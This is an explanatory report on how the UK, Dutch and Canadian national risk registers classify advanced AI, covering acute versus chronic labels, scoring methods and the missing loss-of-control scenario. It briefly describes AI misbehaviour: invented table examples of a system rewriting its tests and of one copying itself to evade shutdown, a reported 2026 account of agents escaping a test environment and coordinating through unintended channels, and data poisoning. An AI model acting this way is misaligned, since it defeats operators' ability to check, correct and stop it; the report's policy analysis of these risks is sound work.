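# How national risk registers classify advanced AI risks

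## What a national risk register is and how a risk gets onto one

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious risks to the country, usually with a rating of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and power failures are typical entries. Official names vary (Canada has a National Risk Profile), but the documents serve much the same purpose, so this report calls them all risk registers. Governments now also have to decide what to do about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including those that act with little human supervision. Where AI ends up in a register depends a good deal on how officials choose and score risks.

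### Purpose, readers and the classified original

The United Kingdom's register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's introductory guide, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). It is written for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, charities and public bodies. A government website gives households separate advice. England also has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers that write registers for their own areas. For example, planners in Cumbria prioritise fuel deliveries for rural communities, and those in London prioritise safety in high-rise housing.

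The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) explains that officials look for a range of risks broad enough to represent those left off the list, then plan for the consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of essential services. For example, a hospital without electricity needs generators and fuel whether a storm or a saboteur cut the supply. If someone proposes a new entry, on AI or anything else, and the harm would look much like that of a risk already listed, officials can answer that existing plans may cover a large part of it.

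The UK government withholds some of the assessment for reasons of national security and commercial confidentiality. In the 2025 edition, officials grouped the most sensitive risks by theme and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores, so readers see one figure where the classified version has several. The government acknowledges in its 2026 guide that it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. In a December 2021 press release carried by Wired-Gov, a House of Lords committee called for a presumption of publication, with exceptions only where disclosure would pose a direct national security risk. The government now describes its approach as "transparent by default", though it still groups the most sensitive risks.

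### From proposal to matrix

A risk begins as a proposal. To collect candidates, the Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials consult experts in the UK and devolved governments, scientists, independent specialists and emergency practitioners. Some candidates fall at this stage. An older paper on the NSRA's method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, lists the possible reasons:

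- The effects would be too small to challenge central government.
- The chance of the scenario in the next one to two years is below 1 in 100,000. (The paper also prints this as 0.00001%, which is really 1 in 10 million.)
- Another, more likely risk would have similar effects.
- The description is so specific that assessors cannot complete parts of the assessment.
- There is too little evidence to assess it.

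Officials kept such candidates "under review" to reconsider later. Lack of evidence is the obvious obstacle for a new technology because it has had little time to build up a record of disasters.

A risk that passes needs an owner. In the UK, the owner is the lead government department, which must estimate the risk's likelihood and impact and ensure that planning, response and recovery arrangements exist. A specialist body may do the technical work. For example, the Met Office, the national weather service, assesses severe space weather with help from an outside expert group. In the Netherlands, a network of analysts does much of the assessment.

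The next step is to write a scenario that describes one version of the event in enough detail to estimate the damage. UK planners use the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They use it to prepare, and it is not a forecast of what will probably happen.

One such scenario is a national power outage, risk 25a in the 2026 register. In the 2025 edition, the UK government describes a total failure of Great Britain's electricity transmission system in winter, when demand is high. Everyone without a backup generator loses power instantly and without warning. The outage also disrupts telecommunications, water, sewage, fuel and gas networks, and people die. Engineers reconnect small pockets of consumers within hours, and within a few days a stable "skeletal network" supplies a significant share of demand. Restoring power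 fully could take up to seven days, although some critical services might take several months to recover, depending on the damage. The government doesn't specify a cause, since extreme weather, a cyber attack or a cascade of technical faults could each bring the system down. A regional failure has a separate scenario because its effects would be smaller and planners would have to respond differently.

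Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power, so officials rely partly on foreign experience. They cite a 2019 failure that left millions in South America without electricity and, in the latest edition, the 2025 voltage surge that blacked out much of Spain and Portugal. An event can enter the register without having happened in the country, as long as assessors can describe how it would unfold and find something comparable elsewhere.

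Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then review the owner's work. They add or correct information, identify uncertainties and help resolve inconsistencies between the impact scores of different risks. The UK government draws reviewers from industry, charities, academia and local bodies as well as from within government, partly to guard against groupthink.

Assessors rate each scenario's likelihood and impact on a scale from 1 to 5. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within a set period. Impact combines seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic loss, disruption to essential services and damage to international relations. Assessors also record how confident they are in each rating, given the quality of the evidence and the assumptions they had to make. The register plots each risk as a dot on a grid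 of likelihood against impact, called the risk matrix, with lines extending from the dot to show that confidence. Each step on the likelihood scale is about five times as probable as the one before, so very rare and fairly common events fit on a single chart. The national power outage has a low likelihood and the highest impact rating, "catastrophic".

That combination creates work far outside government. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, checks whether the companies bound by its grid connection code can meet a 72-hour resilience standard that it considers critical to restoring supply. At its latest count, 202 of the 443 companies had met the standard.

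Canada follows a similar sequence to Britain's. Under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, officials identify threats and hazards, prepare scenarios with causes and consequences, estimate probability and severity, and then evaluate the result. Canada also invites First Nations, Métis and Inuit representatives to take part in the assessment sessions.

British officials used to prepare the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) as a single exercise. The 2023 register drew on an NSRA completed the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Since the 2025 edition, officials have reassessed risks on a rolling basis, so a department can revise a score or add an entry when the evidence changes. In 2026 they raised the impact rating of a water supply failure to catastrophic after further analysis, and added a "digital resilience failure"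 that reflects lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024.

### How much hangs on the scenario

Every later step, including the plans, depends on the choice of scenario. For space weather the choice is fairly easy, because the Carrington event, a solar storm of 1859, provides a historical benchmark. The Met Office uses a storm of roughly that size. In 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5–25%. Even for this risk, the government does not yet have a good understanding of the full range of impacts and cascading effects, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026).

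The flaw in the pandemic entry did more harm. British planners had long ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks, but they built the worst case around influenza and assumed that a plan for flu would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. The high ranking did not ensure that the plans would suit Covid-19. In his foreword to the 2025 register, the minister responsible for resilience conceded that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. The Cabinet Office has since widened its approach to cover all five routes of transmission.

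The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticises current resilience plans as largely out of date because they address single emergencies, such as a power outage or a cyber attack, and neglect emergencies that happen together or trigger one another. The criticism is more about planning than scoring, but listing risks as separate scenarios encourages treating them one at a time.

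### Malicious risks, non-malicious risks and AI

British assessors divide risks into malicious ones, such as terrorist and cyber attacks, and non-malicious ones, such as accidents and natural hazards. They use data, models and expert analysis to estimate how likely a non-malicious risk is over the next five years. For malicious risks they look only two years ahead, because these threats change faster, and they consider what the attackers want, what they are able to do and how vulnerable the targets are.

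The same harm can appear in two entries with different ratings. The 2026 register has an entry for the failure of water infrastructure and a new one for a cyber attack on a water company's control systems. People lose their water supply in both, but the failure is rated as having a catastrophic impact, while the attack is rated as having a "moderate" impact and a likelihood of 5–25%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

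With AI, the question of who intended what becomes harder, and four terms help to keep the cases apart. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of an AI system | A criminal has an AI system find and exploit weak points in a hospital's network |
| Accident | Harm that nobody intended, from a fault or a mistake | An AI system that helps to run a power grid misreads a broken sensor and cuts off a city |
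| Misaligned system | An AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend | A programming system, told to make software pass its tests, rewrites the tests |
| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, constrain or stop an AI system | A system copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down |

Misuse is classed as a malicious risk, and accidents as non-malicious. A misaligned system is hard to classify because no person intends the harm, yet the system may work towards it as persistently as an attacker would. Misalignment does not always mean loss of control. The programming system in the table is misaligned, but its users can read what it did, undo it and switch the system off. A person could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing a system designed to resist shutdown, which would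 also be misuse.

### Four places for AI

A register can treat advanced AI as an acute event, meaning a discrete emergency with its own entry and scenario. The loss-of-control example above would be such an entry if its scenario specified that the system disables payment networks for a week. A register can also treat AI as a long-term risk, a continuing problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life and that officials address through policy over many years. AI can also be an amplifier, which makes other listed risks more likely or more harmful without being listed as an event itself. In its 2026 guide, the UK government gives the example of AI automating cyber attacks, which makes them faster and allows less skilled attackers to carry them out. Finally, a register can leave AI out altogether.

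A single government may use more than one of these. The same British guide names AI among the long-term risks a few pages after describing its effect on cyber attacks. The placement of each specific AI risk also matters, because a register with an entry on AI-assisted fraud may contain nothing on misaligned systems.

Absence is the hardest of the four to interpret. Officials may have considered an AI scenario and set it aside for lack of evidence, or decided that an existing entry covers its consequences. They may have assessed it in the classified version and withheld it from the public one. Or nobody may have proposed it. Readers usually cannot tell which from the published register alone.

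## Acute and chronic risks: how the United Kingdom classifies AI

The UK government divides national risks into acute and chronic risks. Acute risks are discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, while a separate publication, the Chronic Risks Analysis, covers chronic risks, including AI.

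### What separates the two classes

Acute and chronic risks differ partly in speed, but more in the kind of response they need. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) says that chronic risks generally take longer to develop, "but not always". A government responds to a chronic risk by changing its strategy, policies or routine operations, while an acute risk may require an emergency response. Demographic change, for example, is on the chronic list. An ageing population requires years of decisions about care and pensions, and does not create an incident that emergency services could attend.

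The UK does not classify risks as acute or chronic by their severity. Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive drugs, is a chronic risk, and in 2023 officials estimated that it killed 7,600 people a year in the UK. An acute scenario receives the top score for fatalities at just over 1,000 deaths.

Officials can also move a risk from one class to the other. The 2020 register included both acute and chronic risks. Officials left chronic risks out of the 2022 classified assessment to make it more useful to emergency planners, and the 2023 public register left them out too. Serious and organised crime, which the government estimates costs the UK at least £37 billion a year, was removed at that point because officials now defined it as chronic. The government promised a new process for assessing chronic risks but did not publish the results for almost two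 years.

### AI in the 2023 and 2025 registers

The 2023 register had 89 entries, none of them about AI. Officials instead discussed AI in the chapter on method, as one of four examples of chronic risks, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. But they also wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Their two examples were more misinformation and disinformation, and a less competitive economy if the country handled AI badly. Both are gradual harms, so neither is an example of an acute risk.

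The passage on AI was also less detailed than those around it. Officials gave a measured temperature rise of 1.2°C in the UK for climate change and numbers of deaths for antimicrobial resistance. For AI, they acknowledged uncertainty about its effects and then mostly listed policies, including a 2021 national strategy, a forthcoming international summit on AI safety and a planned central team to identify and monitor AI risks.

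The next edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) came out in January 2025. It kept the sentence about AI spanning both classes, but also listed 26 chronic risks that the government's new process had identified, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" under technology and cyber security. The analysis behind the list was still internal and classified. Again, none of the 89 acute entries was about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) confirmed that AI is classified as a chronic risk and said that a separate government register of AI risks covers loss of control.

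The classification became firmer between 2023 and 2025, but officials never explained why they chose one class for a risk they still described as both acute and chronic.

### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* on 8 July 2025 and calls it its first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks. The Cabinet Office prepared it with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and long-term trends. The analysis groups 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. All have full entries except end-to-end encryption, which is listed without one because the government is still reviewing its analysis of that risk.

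The four-page AI entry focuses on "cutting-edge frontier AI", meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks, but it notes that many of the risks apply to other AI systems too. It lists three lasting challenges: AI could outpace safety measures, people could misuse it, and it could disrupt society and the economy. Almost all of the remaining text covers the second and third.

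Much of the evidence concerns misuse. Criminals can use generative AI to commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material. It can also help hostile groups make convincing disinformation and people with little skill attempt cyber attacks that were once beyond them. Attackers can also target AI itself through "data poisoning", inserting harmful material into a model's training data to skew its outputs.

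AI can also cause harm without an attacker. A model trained on biased data can make unfair decisions, and officials suggest that a lack of diversity among developers could make this worse. They also raise concerns about privacy, copyright, energy consumption and unequal global access to the technology. They think businesses may use frontier AI more to assist workers than to replace them entirely, but warn that automation could disrupt a range of industries and reduce income tax receipts if fewer people are in work.

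Officials then give three examples of the country's vulnerabilities. Biased data could harm already disadvantaged groups, repetitive jobs in finance and insurance are especially easy to automate, and progress in AI may increase the risk of cyber attacks.

The mitigations are also examples, and officials caution that they may not represent current policy. One is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. Another is the NHS AI Lab, which brings together government, health and care providers, academics and technology companies. The third is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024, where universities, intelligence agencies and industry work on cyber resilience. Of the three, the institute's testing relates most clearly to how frontier models behave.

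For the future, officials separate short-term trajectories from longer-term uncertainties, without giving dates for either:

- In the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could increase distrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who have lost their jobs. Easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models that anyone can download, could help less sophisticated attackers.
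- In the longer term, officials do not know how many jobs AI will displace or create. They also describe a possible arms race, in which countries that want economic and military advantages find it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

AI also appears in other entries. In the entry on skills shortages, officials suggest that AI could gradually replace software coders, accountants and analysts, but also that it may assist accountants more than it replaces them. In the entry on large technology companies, they warn that dominant firms can raise more money to develop AI, which concentrates the risk in fewer companies.

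Each entry ends with a diagram of its links to other risks, and the AI diagram shows seven. Five are to other chronic risks: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people and the dominance of global technology companies. The other two are to acute risks. AI could help attackers carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks, and they might use frontier AI to design biological weapons, a risk that officials link to the register's entries on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. In both cases, AI makes it easier for people to cause harm deliberately.

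Some of the evidence was already old in July 2025. Officials cite a 2023 review for their claim that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. Their examples of what AI can do include passing exams and creating images from text. In September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), described rather different abilities in *Artificial intelligence update*, telling Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend.

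The publishing schedule makes the problem worse, because AI is one of the fastest-moving risks on either list but is in the document with the slower timetable. The government can revise an acute risk whenever the evidence changes, but it describes the Chronic Risks Analysis as a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament.

In April 2026, four MPs (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) jointly called on the government to give Parliament and the public its analysis for managing four chronic technology risks, including AI. The published entry on AI, nine months old by then, describes the risk and gives examples of mitigations, but it contains no targets, deadlines or budget that Parliament could use to judge how well the government is managing the risk.

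### Why AI has no likelihood or impact score

The government says it does not score chronic risks because they are systemic and enduring, which makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective.

Likelihood and impact are both hard to score for AI. Criminals already use AI for fraud, so the likelihood of that part of the entry would be 100%, which doesn't help planners judge how bad the problem will become. Assessors can add up the deaths and costs of a flood once it ends, but the effect of AI on employment has no obvious end, and later policies will change it.

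That argument works well for bias, job losses and distrust, but it is weaker for harms at the other end of the diagram, such as biological attacks. A biological attack is a discrete event whether or not the attackers used AI, and the government scores such attacks in the register. AI as a whole has no score because the heading covers many different harms, some of which could have their own scenarios.

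Officials used a three-part method instead of scoring the risks. They gathered published evidence and had experts in government and universities challenge it. They held workshops, or drew on existing government scenarios, to explore how each risk might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. Each arrow on the map shows whether one risk reinforces or diminishes another, but not by how much.

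Officials also suggest an exercise for organisations that want to use the analysis. Staff choose several chronic risks, write short scenarios in which the risks combine, and follow one scenario from a year ahead to 20 years or more. They then choose their three most important responses. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and attacks become more frequent and severe. Firms cannot hire enough skilled cyber defenders, so many stay vulnerable. An emergency planner would need more detail, such as which services fail, for how long and how many people are affected.

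The closing chapter of the analysis compares the risks by counting their connections. Challenges to international institutions directly affect the largest number of other risks and vulnerabilities, partly because weak cooperation makes new technologies harder to regulate. State threats have the most connections overall, including 11 to acute risks, and terrorism, cyber security and climate change tie for second. Officials do not name AI among the most connected risks. They mention it mainly as a technology with benefits as well as risks, and give the example of using AI with engineering biology to design new vaccines.

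AI could be a serious risk despite its low count, because officials count every connection equally, regardless of severity. The possible use of frontier AI to design a biological weapon is one connection, and so is the spread of misinformation about AI, although the weapon could kill far more people. Without scores, readers cannot rank AI against climate change in the same document, let alone against a pandemic in the National Risk Register.

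### The missing harm

Neither the AI entry nor the closing chapter mentions loss of control. The closest phrase is about AI "outpacing safety measures", and officials do not describe what might happen if it did. The phrase could equally cover a system that escapes its operators' control or a chatbot that helps someone commit fraud because its safeguards are out of date.

The rest of the entry follows the same pattern, describing people misusing AI, biased systems treating people unfairly, and automation disrupting the economy. It does not mention misaligned systems. Even in the passage on an arms race, officials worry that countries will fail to agree on how to manage misuse.

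The public analysis omits loss of control, although Jarvis's answer shows that officials cover it elsewhere. The omission limits what readers can conclude from the chronic label, because the published assessment behind it is about misuse, bias and economic change. Officials have not published a similar argument that loss of control would be gradual.

### What changed in July 2026

The 2026 edition still classifies AI as a chronic risk. The UK government's guide lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

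The new register has 95 entries, including 8 linked scenarios. These scenarios appear to be additional versions of the same risk, such as river flooding alongside coastal flooding, because the risk matrix contains exactly eight such versions. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), officials added seven risks and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. These changes account for the rise from 89 entries. None of the old entries covered an AI event, nor do any of the additions that officials have named, so AI still has no acute entry under its own name.

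Under the heading "technology and AI", officials add a digital resilience failure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure and a disruption to data infrastructure. They explain that technological progress, including in AI, has made people dependent on vulnerable systems. The entries cover the failure of those systems.

Infosecurity Magazine describes two of the scenarios. In the cyber attack on data infrastructure, a sophisticated attacker strikes one or more colocation data centres, which house computers for many organisations. The attacker can steal customer information and intellectual property. Disaster recovery takes days to weeks, but restoring the information could take years. The scenario allows for up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

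A digital resilience failure would spread further. It could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, and smartphones would fail widely. On the guide's matrix it has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "significant" impact. Infosecurity Magazine reports much wider ranges, from 1% to more than 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. These ranges probably show the assessors' uncertainty around the matrix's single point. If so, the assessors had little confidence in where to place a large technological failure, even after the global outage of July 2024.

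Officials mention AI most directly as something that speeds up cyber attacks by people. The Cabinet Office also links the new cyber entries, in which people are again the attackers, to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI.

The guide also requires the owner of each risk to provide evidence, every time officials update the register, of how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". The chronic risks that owners must consider include AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains. For example, the department that owns the risk of a cyber attack on a water company would have to consider whether AI helps attackers find weaknesses in the control systems.

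The guide's new rule is firmer than the March answer on simultaneous emergencies in which Jarvis (2026, *National Security*) told Parliament that policy makers are "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks. The rule should at least stop a department from treating AI as somebody else's responsibility. However, officials do not say in the guide whether they will publish the evidence, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how thoroughly each department has done the work.

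The rule also covers only events already on the list. An owner can ask how AI would worsen a power cut or a terrorist attack, but no existing owner would have to look for a different kind of emergency that an AI system could start.

### Heatwaves, outbreaks and AI

A subject labelled as a chronic risk can also have acute entries. Many already do, as these examples from the 2025 and 2026 editions show.

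| Chronic risk | Related acute entries | How they are connected |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Heatwaves, flooding, wildfire | A warmer climate makes some extreme weather more frequent and severe |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Pandemic | Doctors have fewer drugs that work against secondary infections |
| Animal diseases | Foot and mouth disease, avian influenza, African horse sickness, African swine fever | Each entry is a major outbreak of one disease |
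| AI | Cyber attacks, CBRN attacks | Attackers gain speed, skill or knowledge |

Climate change is the simplest case. It has no score, but a heatwave is rated as having a 1–5% likelihood over five years and a significant impact. Responding to climate change by reducing emissions and adapting buildings takes decades, while hospitals, railways and power companies need a plan for a particular hot week. Planners can prepare for a heatwave without settling how much climate change contributed to it.

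The two lists match even more closely on animal disease. Officials assess the long-term problem in the Chronic Risks Analysis and score four specific outbreaks in the register, and they evidently see no contradiction in doing both.

The 2025 register, by contrast, has no entry for an outbreak of a drug-resistant infection. Officials instead describe antimicrobial resistance through a pandemic in which antibiotics have stopped working, so more patients die of bacterial infections that follow the original illness. The acute entry on emerging infectious diseases does not cover a drug-resistant outbreak well, since the government's examples, Ebola and hantavirus, are viral diseases that antibiotics do not treat.

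The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) complements the National Risk Register with a closer look at health risks over the next five years. Antimicrobial resistance is a key driver of how several of those risks will affect the country, according to the Clinical Services Journal's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness*. It is still a driver of other emergencies and has no event of its own in the National Risk Register.

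AI is currently in much the same position as antimicrobial resistance. Its clearest acute entries are cyber attacks and CBRN attacks, because the government itself links them to AI. The new entry on interference in democracy is another candidate. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it includes a deterioration of online information, and the Chronic Risks Analysis had already warned that AI can produce convincing misinformation. All of these entries involve people who intend harm.

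The classification of AI accidents is less clear. An AI system could in principle cause a digital resilience failure by installing a faulty update on thousands of computers. Officials do not name AI as a cause in the existing entry, but the entry would still help hospitals and banks prepare. It would be less useful if the system kept making changes while engineers tried to repair the damage, because officials based the entry on the 2024 outage, which offers little experience of that problem.

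The government has recently begun to prepare for such cases. In his September statement, which did not mention the National Risk Register, Narayan described incidents over the summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their operators intended. One agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. Hundreds of others coordinated over several days through unintended channels. All the incidents arose in testing or development, some with deliberately reduced safeguards, and Narayan said that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. Even so, the government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

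A month later, the Cabinet Office named the risk in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October. Officials said they would look at whether stronger cyber security law could protect hospitals and utilities from "AI loss of control risk". They also warned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies that governments are set up to handle. The government defines an acute risk as a sudden incident that needs an emergency response, but the July register has no entry for such an incident started by an AI system.

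## Slow-building threats and wild cards: how the Netherlands classifies AI

Like the United Kingdom, the Netherlands scores some national risks and leaves others unscored, but it divides the unscored ones into two categories. Slow-building threats have little immediate impact but could seriously harm national security in 10 to 20 years. Wild cards are events that analysts can conceive of but find hard to imagine. Both categories appear in the country's main assessment, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (government-wide national security risk analysis, 2022). The assessment also mentions AI briefly, in connection with future cyber attacks.

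### Who assesses the risks, and how

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid is a network of national security analysts. Its seven core members are the public health institute RIVM, the applied research organisation TNO, the international relations institute Clingendael, the economic research firm SEO, the justice ministry's research centre WODC, and the general and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD. Universities, companies and regional emergency authorities contribute when the network needs their expertise. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) commissioned the 2022 analysis.

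The seven Dutch organisations are jointly responsible for the content of the whole analysis and apply one method to every threat, whereas British ministries each score the risks they own.

The method starts from six national interests: territorial security, physical security, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. National security is at stake when a threat to at least one of them could disrupt society. The threat can be deliberate or accidental and can come from inside or outside the kingdom.

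The analysts sorted the threats into nine themes: climate and natural disasters, infectious diseases, major accidents, extremism and terrorism, interference in the democratic state, international and military threats, economic threats, cyber threats, and threats to critical infrastructure. Each theme contains narrower categories, which contain scenarios. Flooding, for example, has one scenario for floods from the sea and another for floods from rivers. None of the 32 categories in the network's overview is about AI.

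In January and February 2022, experts rated more than 60 scenarios on two five-step scales, one for how likely each was within about five years and one for how much harm it would do. A flood from the sea and a pandemic like Covid-19 were rated the most harmful. The scenarios are illustrations and are not meant to cover every form a threat could take, so the lack of an AI category does not mean the analysts thought an AI emergency impossible.

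The network does not decide which threats deserve priority. The government does that in a separate security strategy, which draws on the analysis.

### Two categories without scores

A five-year horizon leaves out dangers that develop more slowly, so the analysts added slow-building threats in 2022. They define these as threats that do not directly have a large impact on national security but can have a considerable one over 10 to 20 years. Some are developments that gradually cause harm, and others are series of small events that each seem unimportant but together do serious harm.

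The shortage of technically trained staff is one such gradual development, and may in time leave companies that run power or telecoms networks with too few people to keep their systems resilient. The effects of foreign takeovers of Dutch start-ups can also add up. Losing one has little effect on the economy, because most are small and have little revenue, but a continuing loss of knowledge could weaken the economy or strengthen a foreign power.

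The definition also includes a tipping point. According to the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, slow-building threats often pass a point after which the problems are very hard to counter. Because such threats can build up steadily "under the radar", people often realise only afterwards that something irreversible has happened. A danger that becomes relevant only in 10 or 20 years may therefore need action now.

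Wild cards are less obvious scenarios that are conceivable but harder to imagine. Their consequences are often very uncertain, but the analysts generally expect a large impact if one occurs. The definition sets no time horizon and does not require a tipping point.

The analysts describe both categories only in words, as a supplement to the scored scenarios. Their chapter on the economy suggests this is partly because the effects of a steady loss of knowledge are uncertain and unfold over many years, which makes both impact and likelihood hard to estimate.

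### AI in the 2022 analysis

The reference to AI is in the chapter on cyber threats. Experts scored five scenarios for that theme, and the chapter's diagram adds a few related ones from other themes. None of these scenarios is about AI. They include an attack on a cloud provider, ransomware in the health sector, an attack on control systems in the chemical industry and a configuration error at a large internet company.

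Most of these scenarios received fairly low impact ratings. The analysts warn that the ratings depend on effects that are very hard to predict, because organisations keep connecting their systems without knowing how a failure in one would spread to others. They do not expect prediction to become easier, and cite the slow-building threats of "advanced AI-based cyberattacks" and quantum computing, which could make current encryption unsafe.

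The chapter contains nothing more about AI. The analysts do not explain how such attacks would differ from ordinary ones, or where the tipping point would lie. There may not be one, since a country can recover from a cyber attack and improve its defences, even if attackers keep getting better.

The 10-to-20-year horizon also soon looked too long for AI-assisted attacks in general. By the network's definition, a slow-building threat identified in 2022 would have its main effect between about 2032 and 2042. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT four months after the analysis came out, and by the end of 2024 the Dutch intelligence services were reporting that hackers used AI to write phishing emails and malware. They added that AI's influence on attacks was not yet clearly visible, so the advanced attacks the analysts had in mind may still have been some way off.

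AI appears in the main report as a slow-building threat, and only as a tool for attackers. The analysts covered their wild cards in nine separate reports, one for each theme.

### Existing threats made worse

Officials returned to AI twice in 2024, first in Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), a review of how the risks had changed. The NCTV requested the review to help update how the government carries out its security strategy. It goes through the themes of the 2022 analysis and adds a survey of new technologies, which includes a chapter on AI and another on robotics and autonomous systems.

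The analysts also discuss AI under infectious diseases. They expect it could help laboratories analyse the DNA of possible pathogens very quickly, or monitor waste water for signs of an outbreak. It could also help people with bad intentions find information about harmful agents, although they would still need money, equipment and materials. The analysts conclude that the overall threat from infectious diseases has not changed significantly. For this theme and for natural disasters, they explain which dangers are growing or shrinking but do not rescore the scenarios.

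In December the two intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV) published a longer study of AI alone, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (roughly, "Strengthened threats in a world full of AI"). It organises its findings by the same six interests as the 2022 analysis.

| National interest | What it covers | Findings on AI in December 2024 |
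|---|---|---|
| Territorial security | Dutch and allied territory, and digital networks | States are building AI into weapons and military planning, and hackers use it in attacks |
| Physical security | People's lives, health and basic needs | No substantial threat yet, but terrorists might later obtain military AI or use models to develop biological weapons |
| Economic security | An effective and efficient economy | The country could become too dependent on foreign technology companies and governments |
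| Ecological security | The natural environment | Nobody is using AI to damage nature deliberately, but the computers need a lot of electricity and cooling water |
| Social and political stability | A society in which people live together under democratic rule of law | AI can produce disinformation, extremist propaganda and discriminatory decisions |
| International legal order | Rules and agreements that support peace and security | The United States and China are competing for technological leadership |

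The agencies concluded that AI very probably strengthens existing threats, some more than others. AI was already being used for disinformation. In July 2024 the two intelligence services and the police had helped disrupt a Russian influence campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on X. On biological weapons, the agencies cited a test by the research organisation RAND, which found that the language models of the time could not help to make one. Extremists were probably using AI to spread more propaganda, but the agencies doubted that this led more people to radicalise.

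According to the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, the threat to national security comes from how people use AI and what they intend, not from AI itself. For example, one person may use ChatGPT to summarise a long report and another to write fraudulent emails.

That is a narrower view than the one behind the 2022 analysis. The analysts' network defines a threat as a demonstrable development, event or phenomenon that can harm security or stability. This definition does not require intent, so it includes floods and could include a malfunctioning AI system. Near the end of their study, the agencies acknowledge that careless use of AI could have consequences ranging from discriminatory decisions to the failure of essential services, but they do not develop this into a scenario.

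The cabinet later cited the study in a letter replying to an advisory report on AI. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published the letter.

### Autonomous systems and loss of control since 2024

The agencies discussed loss of control in one paragraph of their outlook. They wrote that autonomous AI that could gain control over people was no threat to national security for the time being. Some experts, they noted, fear this could happen if people leave more and more important decisions to AI systems, or if the systems try to extend their own influence. Systems that could survive on their own, copy themselves and change themselves would be harder to control. The agencies judged that no existing system could do this, but they did not rule it out entirely, because recent research had shown new models performing some of the relevant tasks.

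The agencies called the idea controversial and, for now, put the chance that it could ever affect national security at "very small". This is a judgement about likelihood rather than a score, because they did not give a period, describe a particular event or estimate the harm. According to an annex, the study does not establish how great a threat AI is.

The agencies also wrote in their introduction that AI would "certainly not" mean the end of humanity, a more confident claim than any in the outlook. Some of their technical judgements quickly became outdated. No system gained control over people in the test incidents that the British AI minister described in September 2026, but those incidents make it harder to rely on a 2024 assessment of what AI cannot do.

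The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, had argued earlier in *In de greep van AI* (2024) that governments should prepare for out-of-control AI, even as a long-term possibility, because people can no longer build in proper guardrails once AI systems are beyond their control. But HCSS doubted that the benefits of discussing the scenario explicitly outweighed the costs. Talk of an "existential threat" could cause moral panic, conspiracy thinking and a social backlash.

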